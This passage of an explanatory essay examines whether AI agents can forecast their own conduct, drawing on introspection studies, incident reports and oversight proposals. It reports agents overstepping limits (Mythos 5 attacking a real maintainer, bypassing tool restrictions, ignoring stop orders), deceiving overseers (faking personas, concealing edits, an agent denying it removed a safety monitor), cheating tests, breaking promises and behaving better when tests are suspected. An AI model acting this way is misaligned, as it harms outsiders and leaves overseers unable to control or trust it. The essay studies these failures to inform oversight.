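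Shiller leaves open the possibility that some models can introspect. The most promising candidates belong to a few companies, and outsiders cannot alter their activations. He argues that because other explanations account for much of what looks like introspection in open models, researchers at those companies should have to show that their models are different. This assumes that we should not expect ordinary training to produce introspection. Someone who did expect it might put the burden of proof elsewhere, but nobody outside Anthropic would be able to repeat Lindsey's test of intentions on Claude.

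### From a present state to future behaviour

Even a model that perfectly reported its current state might be poor at forecasting. An injected concept is active in the network when the researcher asks about it, but a tendency to bypass restrictions may not be active when the engineer asks about it. The tendency may exist only in how the model's parameters would respond to a particular combination of error messages, deadlines and unprotected files. As Blandfort and Pawar suggested to explain their own results, the agent may then have no internal state it could read to learn how often it would bypass a restriction.

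Lindsey distinguishes introspection from self-modelling, in which a model draws on what it has learned about itself. In one earlier study he describes, a model appeared to use separate mechanisms to judge whether it knew of a person or thing and to retrieve the facts. In another, models did only slightly better than chance at predicting which of two equally suitable rules they would follow. Self-modelling could also explain the advantage some models have in cross-prediction tests.

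Some models can nevertheless describe tendencies they acquired in training. After researchers fine-tuned models to make risky choices, the models described themselves as risk-seeking. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to make decisions using randomly chosen weights for different factors, and the model could then report those weights accurately without seeing its own choices. Singh and colleagues note that such reports may come from stored knowledge, not from monitoring the decision as it happens.

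But researchers had deliberately trained these narrow tendencies into the models, with many consistent examples. Models seem much less able to report the habits they pick up in ordinary training, and they mostly describe those habits in generic terms. Variengien observes that recent models have practised very hard tasks in millions of training episodes, yet seem to remember nothing about themselves from the experience. The engineer's agent may have bypassed restrictions many times in training and still have no record of this to consult when she asks.

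## What agents said and did in recorded incidents

The studies described so far used tests designed to measure self-knowledge. Since July 2026, several organisations have also published records of AI agents acting against real people and companies, including what the agents wrote at the time.

The main recorded case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body. In July 2026 it was running seven models on hacking exercises, in which an agent has to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* states that the agents had open internet access and that AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent acted against people or organisations outside the exercise. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one run.

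In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Throughout, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas" that belonged to the exercise.

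AISI's set-up contributed to this. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs faulty instructions led them to believe that the exercise had no permitted solution. But agents also went beyond the exercise in runs where they had everything they needed to solve it properly.

### Replaying the incident

AISI then looked at the model's part in the incident. AISI (2026) describes the question as one of alignment, meaning whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident as follows:

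1. Summarise Mythos 5's work up to the moment before it submitted the malicious code. Long-running agents routinely continue from such summaries because their context is limited.
2. Remove wording that presents real people as simulated, and add up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer's account is older than the exercise.
3. Give a model the summary and let it resume the task for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet access makes up the results of its commands.
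4. Separately, give the model the same summary and ask it directly whether continuing would harm a real person, or whether the maintainer is a permitted target.
5. Compare how often it continues with how it answers.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack would be harmful and outside the exercise, but its behaviour did not change. Even with all 16 clarifications, it continued in all 25 runs, although the researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing.

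They then added a section to the summary ordering the model not to attack and to undo what it had already done, but Mythos 5 still continued in three of 25 runs. The order had far more effect than the facts about the maintainer, even though one of the 16 clarifications was that he was not a permitted target.

Five of the six other models in the main comparison also often continued after summaries that led them to say, when asked, that the attack would harm real people. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, never continued. The size of the gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question. When the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

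### Judging an act and forecasting it

The researchers asked about harm, the limits of the exercise and whether the maintainer was real, but they did not ask the model to predict whether it would go ahead. Mythos 5 might have predicted its own attack if someone had asked, just as a smoker can say that smoking is bad for her and correctly predict that she will smoke tomorrow. The replays therefore show a gap between the model's judgement and its conduct, but they do not show how well it can forecast its own behaviour.

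Researchers could use the same method to test forecasting directly, by asking the model at step 4 how likely it is to continue the attack if the task resumes. With 16 clarifications, an accurate answer would be close to 100%. Blandfort and Pawar's comparison across many behaviours suggests that the model's answer would be too low, but this is a guess. If the engineer's agent tells her that opening the password file would be wrong, she still does not know whether the agent will open it.

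The question about harm is more relevant to blame, because philosophers' epistemic condition mostly concerns awareness of what an act will do. It is unclear whether Mythos 5 had that awareness during the attack, because a model may judge harm correctly when asked but never consider it otherwise. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the replays with an attack included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

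Mythos 5's answers also changed as it worked. In the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications, the researchers asked it about the maintainer after every turn. The longer it had spent on the attack, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated. Another model reviewed the results of Mythos 5's commands and found that they supported this change in only one run and suggested the opposite in 18. An agent's answer before a job may therefore no longer hold once it is well into the work.

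Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for its conclusions about whether the maintainer was real. In 90% of its answers to this question, it treated a settings file for an AI coding assistant as a sign that he was not, although many human programmers use such assistants. In 12%, it argued that the environment must be fake because the date was in 2026, the year the model was released. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured conclusions that let a model finish its task, but they had no access to the training data.

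Anthropic did have access in September 2026, when it assessed four earlier incidents. In these, a testing partner had told Claude models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Mythos 5 again insisted that it was in a simulation, this time while uploading a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic showed the results of the agent's commands, one at a time, to fresh copies of the same model. The copies had less information than the agent but were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system.

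Anthropic could not find a single cause in its training data. Biased reasoning appeared in training runs but did not become more common as training went on. More training on good conduct reduced it.

### How often it happens

An incident shows that a model can say one thing and do another in realistic work. It is much weaker evidence of how often this happens, because people publish incidents only after something has gone wrong. A single run may also differ from what the model usually does. In one of Anthropic's four cases, an internal research model broke into other organisations' systems, realised that they were real, and stopped at once. When Anthropic reran it from points in the same record, the model usually continued.

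Järviniemi and colleagues therefore also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, mostly three to five times each. Each exercise included a list of permitted targets. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main reason found in its reasoning for not trying.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
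|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or not permitted |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or not permitted |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or not permitted |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or not permitted |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or not permitted |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

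GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly refrained from attacking because an attack looked too difficult. Its clean record would therefore be a poor basis for outsiders to predict how it would behave on a job where an attack was easy.

Anthropic's models newer than Mythos 5 did much better, but they also suspected far more often that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 considered this in only 2% of runs. The newer models may have behaved well because of better training or because they recognised the test, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell which. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about the explanation. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs the model correctly wrote that the results of its commands were fabricated.

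The rates also depend heavily on the test. In Anthropic's version, which had no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Both organisations found the highest rate in Mythos 5, but their figures for the newer models differ by a factor of 30 or more. Neither set of figures estimates the rate in ordinary use, where the usual filters are on and nobody has asked for a cyberattack.

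### Who noticed

In the AISI case, AISI discovered the agents' activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Anthropic found its first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts in July. That search missed a fourth incident, which dated from January and was discovered in August. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. None of these investigations started with a warning from the agent.

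The humans involved had not predicted this behaviour either. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release checks did not reveal misalignment this severe, and AISI had not expected agents to use their internet access against real people.

Smaller breaches are closer to what the engineer fears. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude got around limits on a tool, reached data that required a token or a fee, or submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, and Anthropic has notified each agency. Anthropic considers these cases far less severe than the hacking incidents and describes their effects as minimal.

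### Reports made after the act

An agent that cannot forecast an act might still give a truthful account of it afterwards. This matters for answerability, which depends on whether others can ask an agent for its reasons. The engineer could ask her agent what it did, whether that was wrong and why it did it. She can check the first answer against the log, but she may not be able to check the other two that way.

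In an earlier study, AISI tested models for cheating, which it defined as taking a shortcut that was banned or outside the task. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that five models each cheated in between 7.8% and 14.1% of 475 runs. When AISI asked them afterwards, they called the behaviour wrong less than half the time. A model that doesn't call it wrong might be hiding something or might sincerely believe that the shortcut was allowed.

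Answers can also depend on who the model thinks will read them. When answering follow-up questions about its earlier incident, Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm if Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its replies. The internal research model, by contrast, acknowledged that its reasoning had been biased.

Anthropic itself relied too much on such statements. In July it described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. In September it withdrew that judgement and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. By then it had rerun parts of the incidents with altered evidence and examined the models' internal activity. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) summarises Anthropic's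 verdict on the AISI incident as "severe overreach and dishonesty".

Developers can also train models to give more honest accounts. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Joglekar, Chen and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI ask a model, after it has answered, for a confession about how well it followed its instructions. They reward the confession only for honesty, and it does not affect the reward for the original answer. Without this separation, a model that admitted to cheating could lose the reward it had gained by cheating.

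Researchers trained GPT-5-Thinking to confess its faults and tested it in situations designed to provoke misbehaviour, such as cheating on a task. The model often confessed to faults that its main answer had concealed, and training made its confessions modestly more honest. On average, it misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of cases. This figure depends on both how often the model misbehaves and how often it then fails to confess. A model that breaks the rules in 10% of runs and fails to confess half of the breaches would score 5%, as would one that breaks them in 50% of runs and fails to confess a tenth.

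Rewarding honesty helps most when a model recognises that it has done something wrong. If Mythos 5 had convinced itself that the maintainer was part of the exercise, it could sincerely have reported no wrongdoing. An accurate list of what it had done and whom it had contacted would still have helped AISI, because readers could have checked whether the maintainer was real.

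## Using self-forecasts in oversight

An engineer supervising an AI agent could use its self-forecasts to decide whether to give it a task, to decide when it should stop and ask a person, or to judge before deployment how it would behave in situations nobody can test. The forecasts are most useful for deciding whether to give it a task, because the engineer soon learns whether the agent succeeded and can correct later forecasts for past errors.

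### Deciding whether to hand over a task

Suppose that a task is worth 1 to the engineer if the agent succeeds and costs her 1 if it fails. If the chance of success is p, her expected gain is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

Suppose a supervisor gains 1 when an agent succeeds at a task and loses 1 when it fails. A forecast of 77% implies an average gain of 0.54 per task, so she should delegate. But if the agent really succeeds 22% of the time, she will lose 0.56 per task on average. Both percentages come from Kaddour and colleagues' test of Gemini 3 Pro's finished patches.

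If she has kept a record, she can recalibrate the forecasts by replacing each one with the success rate on past tasks that had similar forecasts. Her estimate for a typical task then drops from 77% to about 22%, so she declines the work and avoids the loss. But she also earns nothing from the 22 in every 100 tasks that would have gone well. To profit from those, she needs forecasts that distinguish them from the rest. The table compares two invented agents that each succeed on 22 of 100 tasks and rate 20 of the 100 as especially promising.

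| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes among the 20 promising tasks | 5 (25%) | 14 (70%) |
| Successes among the other 80 | 17 (21%) | 8 (10%) |
| AUROC | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Gain from handing over all 100 | −56 | −56 |
| Best gain after recalibration | 0 | +8 |

Recalibration turns agent A's two ratings into 25% and 21%. Both are below the 50% she needs to break even, so she should decline every task. A better formula would not help, because it would still rely on A's ratings, which hardly distinguish successes from failures. Gemini 3 Pro's AUROC was about as low as A's. With agent B, she can hand over the 20 promising tasks and decline the rest.

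The break-even point also depends on the stakes. If a success has value g and a failure does harm c, she should hand over a task when p is above c / (g + c). Suppose g is 1 and automatic tests catch most bad patches, so that c is only 0.2. The break-even point falls to 17%, and even agent A is worth using for every task. If a failure could delete customer records and c is 9, the break-even point is 90%, and she shouldn't use either agent. Reducing the harm from failures may therefore help her more than improving the forecasts.

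Recalibration works only if new tasks resemble the recorded ones, though they don't have to be equally hard. The three agents that Suvarna and colleagues tested were overconfident by similar amounts on an easier and a harder set of tasks, so a correction learned on the easier set would have left an average error of only two or three points on the harder one. But a new version of the model could make the record useless. The record also has no outcomes for tasks she declined, so if the agent became good at a kind of task she always declines, she wouldn't find out unless she occasionally let it try one on a copy of the system.

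### Deciding when an agent should stop or ask

The engineer could also program the harness to pause the job if the agent's confidence falls below a set level. But confidence partway through a task has predicted success poorly, and an agent's view of whether it is doing harm can also change as it works. In AISI's replays, an alarm based on Mythos 5's own judgement would have become less likely to go off as its attack continued.

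Another model can watch for trouble instead. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model*, trained a smaller model to forecast when an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about to go wrong. At each step:

1. The agent proposes an action but does not carry it out.
2. The outside model reads the history and the proposed action, and forecasts whether the action will lead to a failure.
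3. If it foresees no problem, the agent goes ahead.
4. Otherwise, it describes the coming failure and how to avoid it, and the agent chooses again.

To create training data, the researchers ran the agent three times on each practice task. Another model then compared successful and failed runs of the same task to find the steps where the failed runs went wrong. With the trained model's warnings, the agent's success rate rose from 54.6% to 78.9% on simulated science tasks and from 72.7% to 80.4% on web tasks.

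In earlier versions, the model helped most on the science tasks when it forecast events up to the next subgoal, which raised success to 66.7%, compared with 58.5% when it forecast only the immediate result of the next action. Forecasting the whole remaining task worked almost as well there, but on the web tasks the agent did slightly worse with it than with no forecast. Passing on only forecasts of problems worked nearly as well as passing on all forecasts, and needed far fewer calls to the agent.

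The outside model had learned from many runs of this agent in the same environments, and an engineer with a new agent would not have those runs. It was also trained to prevent failures at the task, so it might not warn against opening the password file if that were the quickest way to repair the login service. The agent could also ignore warnings, so an engineer worried about restrictions would want the harness to block the action or send it to a person.

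An agent's warnings about its own behaviour may still be useful to its overseer. Suppose that 10% of similar agents would bypass a restriction on a given job. When asked beforehand, 5% of those agents admit it, and 1% of the others wrongly predict that they would. A denial then lowers the probability of a bypass from 10% to about 9.6%, while an admission raises it to about 36%. Nine of every 14 admissions would be false alarms, which the overseer can accept if an extra check takes little effort. It therefore makes sense to add checks after an admission, but not to remove any after a denial.

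### Judging behaviour that nobody can test

Nobody can safely test what an agent would do with control of a real payment system during a crisis. A simulation may differ from the real system in ways that matter, and the agent may notice the differences. An engineer can ask the agent about a situation that has never occurred, but would have no outcomes with which to recalibrate its answers. Training a model to predict itself has also transferred poorly to very different tasks. In the airline evaluation, where self-forecasts would have been most valuable, they gave researchers very little information.

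She has other sources to consult, and each covers different situations.

| Source | Cost | Likely bias | Situations covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own answer | One short query | Usually flattering | Any she can describe |
| The generic-agent question | One short query | Less flattering, but sometimes far too harsh; ignores what is unusual about this agent | Any she can describe |
| The agent's record | Keeping logs and having a person or model study them | Leaves out rare acts and any that nobody detected | Jobs like past ones |
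| A similar model's measured behaviour | Little if someone has published it | Ignores what is unusual about this agent | Those that someone has already measured |
| Direct testing | Building scenarios, running them many times and reviewing the results | Too favourable if the agent recognises the test and behaves better | Those she can build safely |

The two questions cover the most situations only because a model can answer them without any relevant information. Where measurements of other models exist, they have usually predicted behaviour much better than the answers to either question. For the payment system, the engineer could test her agent in the closest simulation she can build and look at how similar models have behaved under comparable pressure. If she is still too uncertain, she can limit what the agent can do, for example by requiring a person to approve every payment.

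### How rewards affect forecasts

Developers could try to improve self-forecasts by rewarding accuracy. A scoring rule sets the reward for each combination of forecast and outcome, and it is proper if a forecaster earns most, on average, by stating the probability it believes. The Brier score is proper. A rule that looks just as reasonable, but isn't proper, pays

1 − |c − Y|,

where c is the forecast and Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A model that believes the chance is 30% earns 0.7 − 0.4c on average, so it should forecast 0%. If it believed 70%, it should forecast 100%. Training with this rule would produce overconfident forecasts even from a model with accurate beliefs.

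A proper scoring rule removes this reason to exaggerate. It does not give the model information it lacks, though training may improve how the model uses the information it has. A model that cannot predict which tasks it will fail scores best by forecasting its overall success rate every time. The rule works as intended only if the forecast has no other consequences for the model and the model can't influence the outcome.

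Forecasts of bad behaviour do tend to have other consequences. Suppose a developer uses the Brier score but also penalises a model for admitting that it might bypass a restriction, perhaps because reviewers mark down answers that sound alarming. If the penalty is λ times the stated probability c, and the true probability is p, the model's expected reward depends on its forecast through

−(c − p)² − λc,

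which is highest at c = p − λ/2. With p at 10% and λ at 0.2, the best forecast is zero. Quite a small penalty is therefore enough to turn an honest 10% into a denial. Such a penalty might help explain why models understate their harmful behaviour, though they could also have learned this from text about how AI assistants should behave. OpenAI designed its confession training to avoid this kind of penalty.

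A model may also earn more by changing its behaviour to match its forecast. Li, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *WMLLM*, trained a model that designs molecules to predict how each candidate will score before an evaluator checks it. The reward for a candidate is

(1 − α) × score + α × (1 − prediction error),

where α sets how much the prediction counts. If α is 0.5, a molecule that scores 0.8 with a prediction error of 0.5 earns 0.65. One that scores only 0.6 with an error of 0.05 earns 0.775, so the formula favours the worse but more predictable molecule. This need not spoil the overall result, since the system found better molecules on average than six other methods that had the same number of evaluations.

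The same incentive could be dangerous in an agent that forecasts its own conduct, because always bypassing restrictions is as easy to predict as never bypassing them. A developer could freeze the agent's parameters and train a separate copy to forecast the agent's behaviour. The copy could not change the behaviour it was predicting, but its forecasts would come from a very similar model rather than from the agent itself.

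An agent's ability to recognise tests causes a different problem, because developers can score forecasts only against behaviour they observe, most of which occurs in tests. Suppose an agent never bypasses restrictions when it suspects a test but does so in 5% of ordinary jobs. In the tests, a forecast of zero would score perfectly and a truthful forecast of 5% would score slightly worse, so a proper scoring rule would reward the misleading answer. Scoring forecasts against logs of ordinary work would correct this, but serious misconduct may be so rare that developers would need a very large number of logs.

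### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic asks Claude to try to be consistent and to "accurately predict your own behaviors when asked". This request is in the list of safe behaviours in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and conduct the company wants from Claude. It comes under honesty towards Claude's "principal hierarchy", meaning Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude and the people who use it. The same list includes behaving the same way whether or not Claude thinks it is being tested, which would make forecasts scored in tests more relevant to ordinary use.

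Another passage compares Claude to a surgeon, who should decline an operation she has concerns about rather than stop partway through. Claude should likewise raise concerns before starting a task, because half-finished work can do more harm than finishing or never starting. To do this well, it has to anticipate problems that may arise only later.

Anthropic also warns that training may have given Claude mistaken beliefs or flawed values without Claude knowing, and gives this as a reason for human oversight. A model with such a flaw could answer a question about its own behaviour honestly and still be wrong. The constitution might contribute to such errors. Anthropic uses it in training but acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match it, and a model trained on a description of how it should behave may repeat that description when asked how it does behave.

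OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which it reorganised around five values on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. One of the values is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). An agent that is unsure whether it can repair the login service should therefore not sound certain. An update in August had added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

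Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the new Spec also tells models to flag any evidence that they are misaligned. Models should also treat the side effects of their actions as real, even in what looks like a simulation or test, unless someone explicitly tells them otherwise. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, repeatedly failed to take this precaution. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the rule mentions only side effects, since direct effects can be just as real.

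OpenAI says that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). A week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Constantin adds that Microsoft published its own rulebook in September, so at least three large developers now have public standards. Engineers can read these standards to learn what a developer is aiming for, but they need tests to measure how far it has succeeded. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented OpenAI's tests for the Model Spec in March, before the October rewrite.

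### Setting limits before the agent acts

Baum and colleagues propose a form of oversight that does not depend on the agent's self-forecasts. Their example is a research-group leader whose AI secretary handles dozens of messages an hour. If she approves every reply, she loses the time that the agent was supposed to save. If she only reviews its general patterns of behaviour, she may find out too late that it has been revealing unpublished results. They call the solution anticipatory oversight, and it has three phases:

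1. Before the agent starts, she writes what they call a normative agenda, which sets out rules, constraints, values and the conditions under which the agent must hand a matter to her.
2. The agent plans and acts within that agenda. She steps in only when one of those conditions is met.
3. Afterwards, she inspects the logs and the agent's justifications, and revises the agenda.

A manager can do some of this by talking to an employee, for example by asking whether he sees why confidentiality matters and correcting him if he has misunderstood. Baum and colleagues argue that this is unreliable with an AI agent, because a conversation may not change how it is disposed to act. In AISI's replays, Mythos 5 often answered correctly that its attack would harm a real person and then continued it, which supports their argument. The manager's wider purposes therefore have to be explicit in the agenda.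 An agent can respond well to every immediate consideration and still miss those purposes, like a self-driving car that brakes and merges correctly but ignores its passenger's wish to arrive safely rather than quickly.

In the engineer's case, the agenda might forbid the agent from using any password it was not given and require it to stop after two permission errors. She can have the harness count those errors, so that stopping does not depend on the agent recognising it is in trouble. Blocking access to the password file would be safer still.

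Baum and colleagues distinguish failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection in such an agenda. Specification failed in the AISI incident, since nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In the replays, compliance also failed, since Mythos 5 sometimes disobeyed an explicit order to stop. An overseer with a long list of rules may also believe she has more control than she does, an objection the paper discusses as the "illusion of control".

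Self-forecasts can help an overseer find gaps in a test plan if she treats them as hypotheses to test. She could ask the agent which of two situations would be more likely to lead it to bypass a restriction, since models have been somewhat better at such comparisons than at estimating rates. If the agent says it would stop and ask when it met a locked file, she can lock a file in a copy of the system and run the job 50 times to check. If the forecast is wrong, she has only wasted some test runs, whereas relying on it untested could expose real customer records.

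People rely on weather forecasts without testing each one because meteorologists have a long record of forecasts that anyone can compare with the weather. An agent could earn similar trust for a particular kind of task by building such a record, and the engineer could then rely on its recalibrated forecasts for that kind of task until the developer changed the model. She would still need to choose some of her tests without the agent's help, because it may not suggest the situations in which it misjudges itself. She could base these tests on incidents involving other agents, or ask another model to invent them.

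## Whether an AI system can make a commitment

A forecast, unlike a promise, does not commit the forecaster to anything. If the engineer's agent says that it will probably repair the login service by Friday and then fails, its forecast may still have been reasonable. Had it promised the repair, it would have broken its promise, however carefully it had estimated its chances. The engineer may prefer a promise because she has to give her own client a date. Whether the agent can make one depends on what a promise requires and on what will still exist on Friday to keep it.

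### Promising against the evidence

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe describes a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when butter is on his list, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective then writes down butter, the mistake is in the record. An expression of intention is like the shopping list, and a prediction is like the record. The agent's statement that it would never bypass a restriction could be an expression of intention or a prediction. A promise goes further than an intention because it gives someone else a claim on the speaker.

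People often make promises despite evidence that they may not keep them. Someone who promises her family to quit smoking probably knows that most attempts fail. If a sincere promise requires her to believe that she will keep it, and beliefs should follow the evidence, she seems to be either insincere or irrational. Marušić (2013), in *Promising against the evidence*, argues that she need not be either. Whether she smokes is up to her, so she can settle the question by deciding, for good reasons, not to. In the 3:AM interview *Evidence Agency and Bad Faith*, he contrasts this with promising the impossible, which is not up to anyone.

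Someone making a commitment should not ignore evidence that she may fail to keep it. *Agency and Evidence*, by Marušić and Schwenkler, describes the problem as how to take such evidence into account without turning a decision into an estimate of what one will do. One answer is to treat the failure rate as a measure of how hard the task is, and to use it to decide how many precautions to take.

Critics think the smoker should promise only to try to quit. *Promising to Try* (2015) argues that responsible people usually do this when they see a significant chance of failure. Marušić anticipated this objection. He replies that if trying requires the smoker to resist every cigarette, she is still promising against the evidence, and if it does not, she has hardly committed herself. The second problem would be worse for the engineer. If her agent promised only to try to respect restrictions and then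 bypassed one, she could not tell from the bypass alone whether it had broken its promise.

Marušić's argument is about what the smoker may believe about herself. An insurer setting her premium would still use the statistics, and the engineer's position is closer to the insurer's. Marušić also assumes that the person who makes the promise will be around to keep it, which is less clear for a language model.

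### What a model's promise could bind

Suppose a support chatbot promises a customer that she will not have to pay a late fee. Thousands of copies of the same model may be answering other customers at that moment, and they have no information about the promise. The promise does not change the model's parameters. If the customer returns the next day, she will probably reach a copy that has no memory of her, and in a year the company may be using a different model.

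A written record, such as a note in the agent's memory or a ticket in the company's system, can preserve the promise. A replacement model could read the record and keep the promise, just as a new employee can keep a predecessor's appointments. It therefore makes more sense to attach the promise to the deployed agent, including its records, or to the company, than to the model. A record can also influence behaviour. In AISI's replays, an order in Mythos 5's summary usually made the model stop its attack, though nobody has shown that a model's own promise would have as much effect.

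*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines an empty commitment as a promise that nothing in an agent's tools or software could carry out. For example, a chatbot that runs only when the user writes cannot keep a promise to send a reminder tomorrow. The study gave models 293 requests for later action, such as reminders and callbacks, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol judged all the replies, including its own. When four small open models had no tools and no information about their own set-up, 45.9% of their replies either made an empty commitment or falsely reported that the action was done. Human annotators disagreed with some of these judgements, but the rate would be at least 31.5% even if all the disputed cases were harmless. The rate for GPT-6.1 Sol was 4.4%, mostly because it told users that it could not do what they asked.

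Even when the small models could schedule reminders, they failed to do so for about 8% of the promises that needed one. Telling the models what their software could do between messages cut the failure rate from 45.9% to 25% when they had no tools, but made no difference when they had a scheduler. Stricter instructions helped more, but also made models refuse to set reminders when they could have.

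Whether a chatbot can keep such a promise depends on its software, so an engineer can check this before anyone relies on it. The model also needs this information, but a sentence in its instructions can provide it, so introspection isn't necessary.

### Keeping track of promises

In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents keep promises that they are able to keep. In a simulated office chat, an agent promises a colleague, say Alice, to do something once a condition is met, such as booking a room once the agenda is final. Other messages follow, and in some versions someone tries to cancel the request. Only Alice, someone she has named, or someone the company's policy authorises can release the agent from its promise.

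Even when nobody cancelled, six models dropped the promise in between 8% and 64% of runs. Part of this came from one task in which the request left out a text that the agent was supposed to post, and some models asked for it instead of posting. The models also made two other kinds of error:

- Smaller models often carried out promises after Alice had released them. Qwen3.5-9B did so in 69% of runs after her own direct cancellation, usually after acknowledging it.
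- Larger models dropped promises on the word of people with no right to cancel them. When a colleague of equal rank told them not to bother, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89% of runs and GPT-6.1 Sol in 83%.

A short policy saying who could cancel a request mostly stopped the larger models from dropping promises whenever anyone told them to, but the smaller ones still lost track of cancellations. When agents kept a written ledger of their promises, four of the five models tested stopped carrying out cancelled ones. GPT-6 Luna handled 49% of cases fully correctly with the policy alone and 83% with the ledger added. The models needed a clear rule and better records, neither of which requires an agent to predict its own behaviour.

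### Promises that are costly to keep

An AI system may break a promise because it gains by doing so, not only because it forgets. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in games where they could gain by breaking their word. In one game, three players each have five tokens and can put any number into a shared pool, which grows by half and is then split equally. If all three contribute everything, each ends up with 7.5 tokens. If one breaks a promise to contribute and keeps all five, that player ends up with 10 and the others with 5 each.

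Across six such games, the models departed from their announced action in 56.6% of scenarios, and individual models averaged from 29% to 68%. They took 73% of opportunities to gain without harming the group and 38% of opportunities to gain while harming it. In most cases, they did not acknowledge in their written reasoning that they were breaking a promise.

These rates are weak evidence of how models would treat a promise to a customer. The researchers assigned the announcements, so the models had not chosen to make them, and the prompt told the models to maximise their own payout. Game theorists use the term "cheap talk" for announcements like these, which do not directly affect payouts. A person playing by the same rules might also see nothing wrong with ignoring one.

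A second experiment let the models write their own announcements. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five agents play ten rounds of each game. In every round, each agent privately stated its plan, made a public announcement, and then acted. Claude Opus 4.6 never acted against its announcement in a game that pays everyone according to the lowest effort in the group, but it did 62% of the time in a game where one player must bear a cost for the whole group. Llama 4 Maverick's rate ranged from 10% to 98.6% across games. No model was reliably honest or dishonest, so a model's record in one game would have been a poor guide to its behaviour in another.

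Where models broke their promises most often, their private plans had described the break beforehand in more than 90% of cases. These plans predicted the models' behaviour well, even though the public promises did not. In one game, however, GPT-5.2 had planned to break only 4.5% of the promises it broke. An agent can therefore predict its own behaviour well and still be untrustworthy, or break a promise without having expected to.

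Breaking an announcement sometimes helped the group. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, Llama agents usually announced that they would order the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which left the group better off. Over the ten rounds, some models became more likely to do what they had announced, while GPT-5.2 became less likely to in one game. When researchers mixed models from different companies, some treated announcements as binding and others did not, and the resulting differences in winnings lasted for all ten rounds.

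### Keeping twenty promises

A high rate of kept promises may still not be enough for someone who needs all of them. Suppose that an agent keeps each promise with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. The chance that it keeps all of twenty promises is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12,

or about 12%, although it will keep 18 of them on average. To have a 90% chance of keeping all twenty, it would have to keep each one with a probability of about 99.5%.

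Copies of one model may not fail independently, since they share the same parameters and often the same servers. In the extreme case, all twenty promises succeed or fail together, so the chance of keeping them all rises to 90%, but there is a 10% chance of breaking every one. A customer with a single promise faces the same 10% risk either way, but the difference matters to the company that has to make good on all twenty.

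### Commitments that do not depend on self-knowledge

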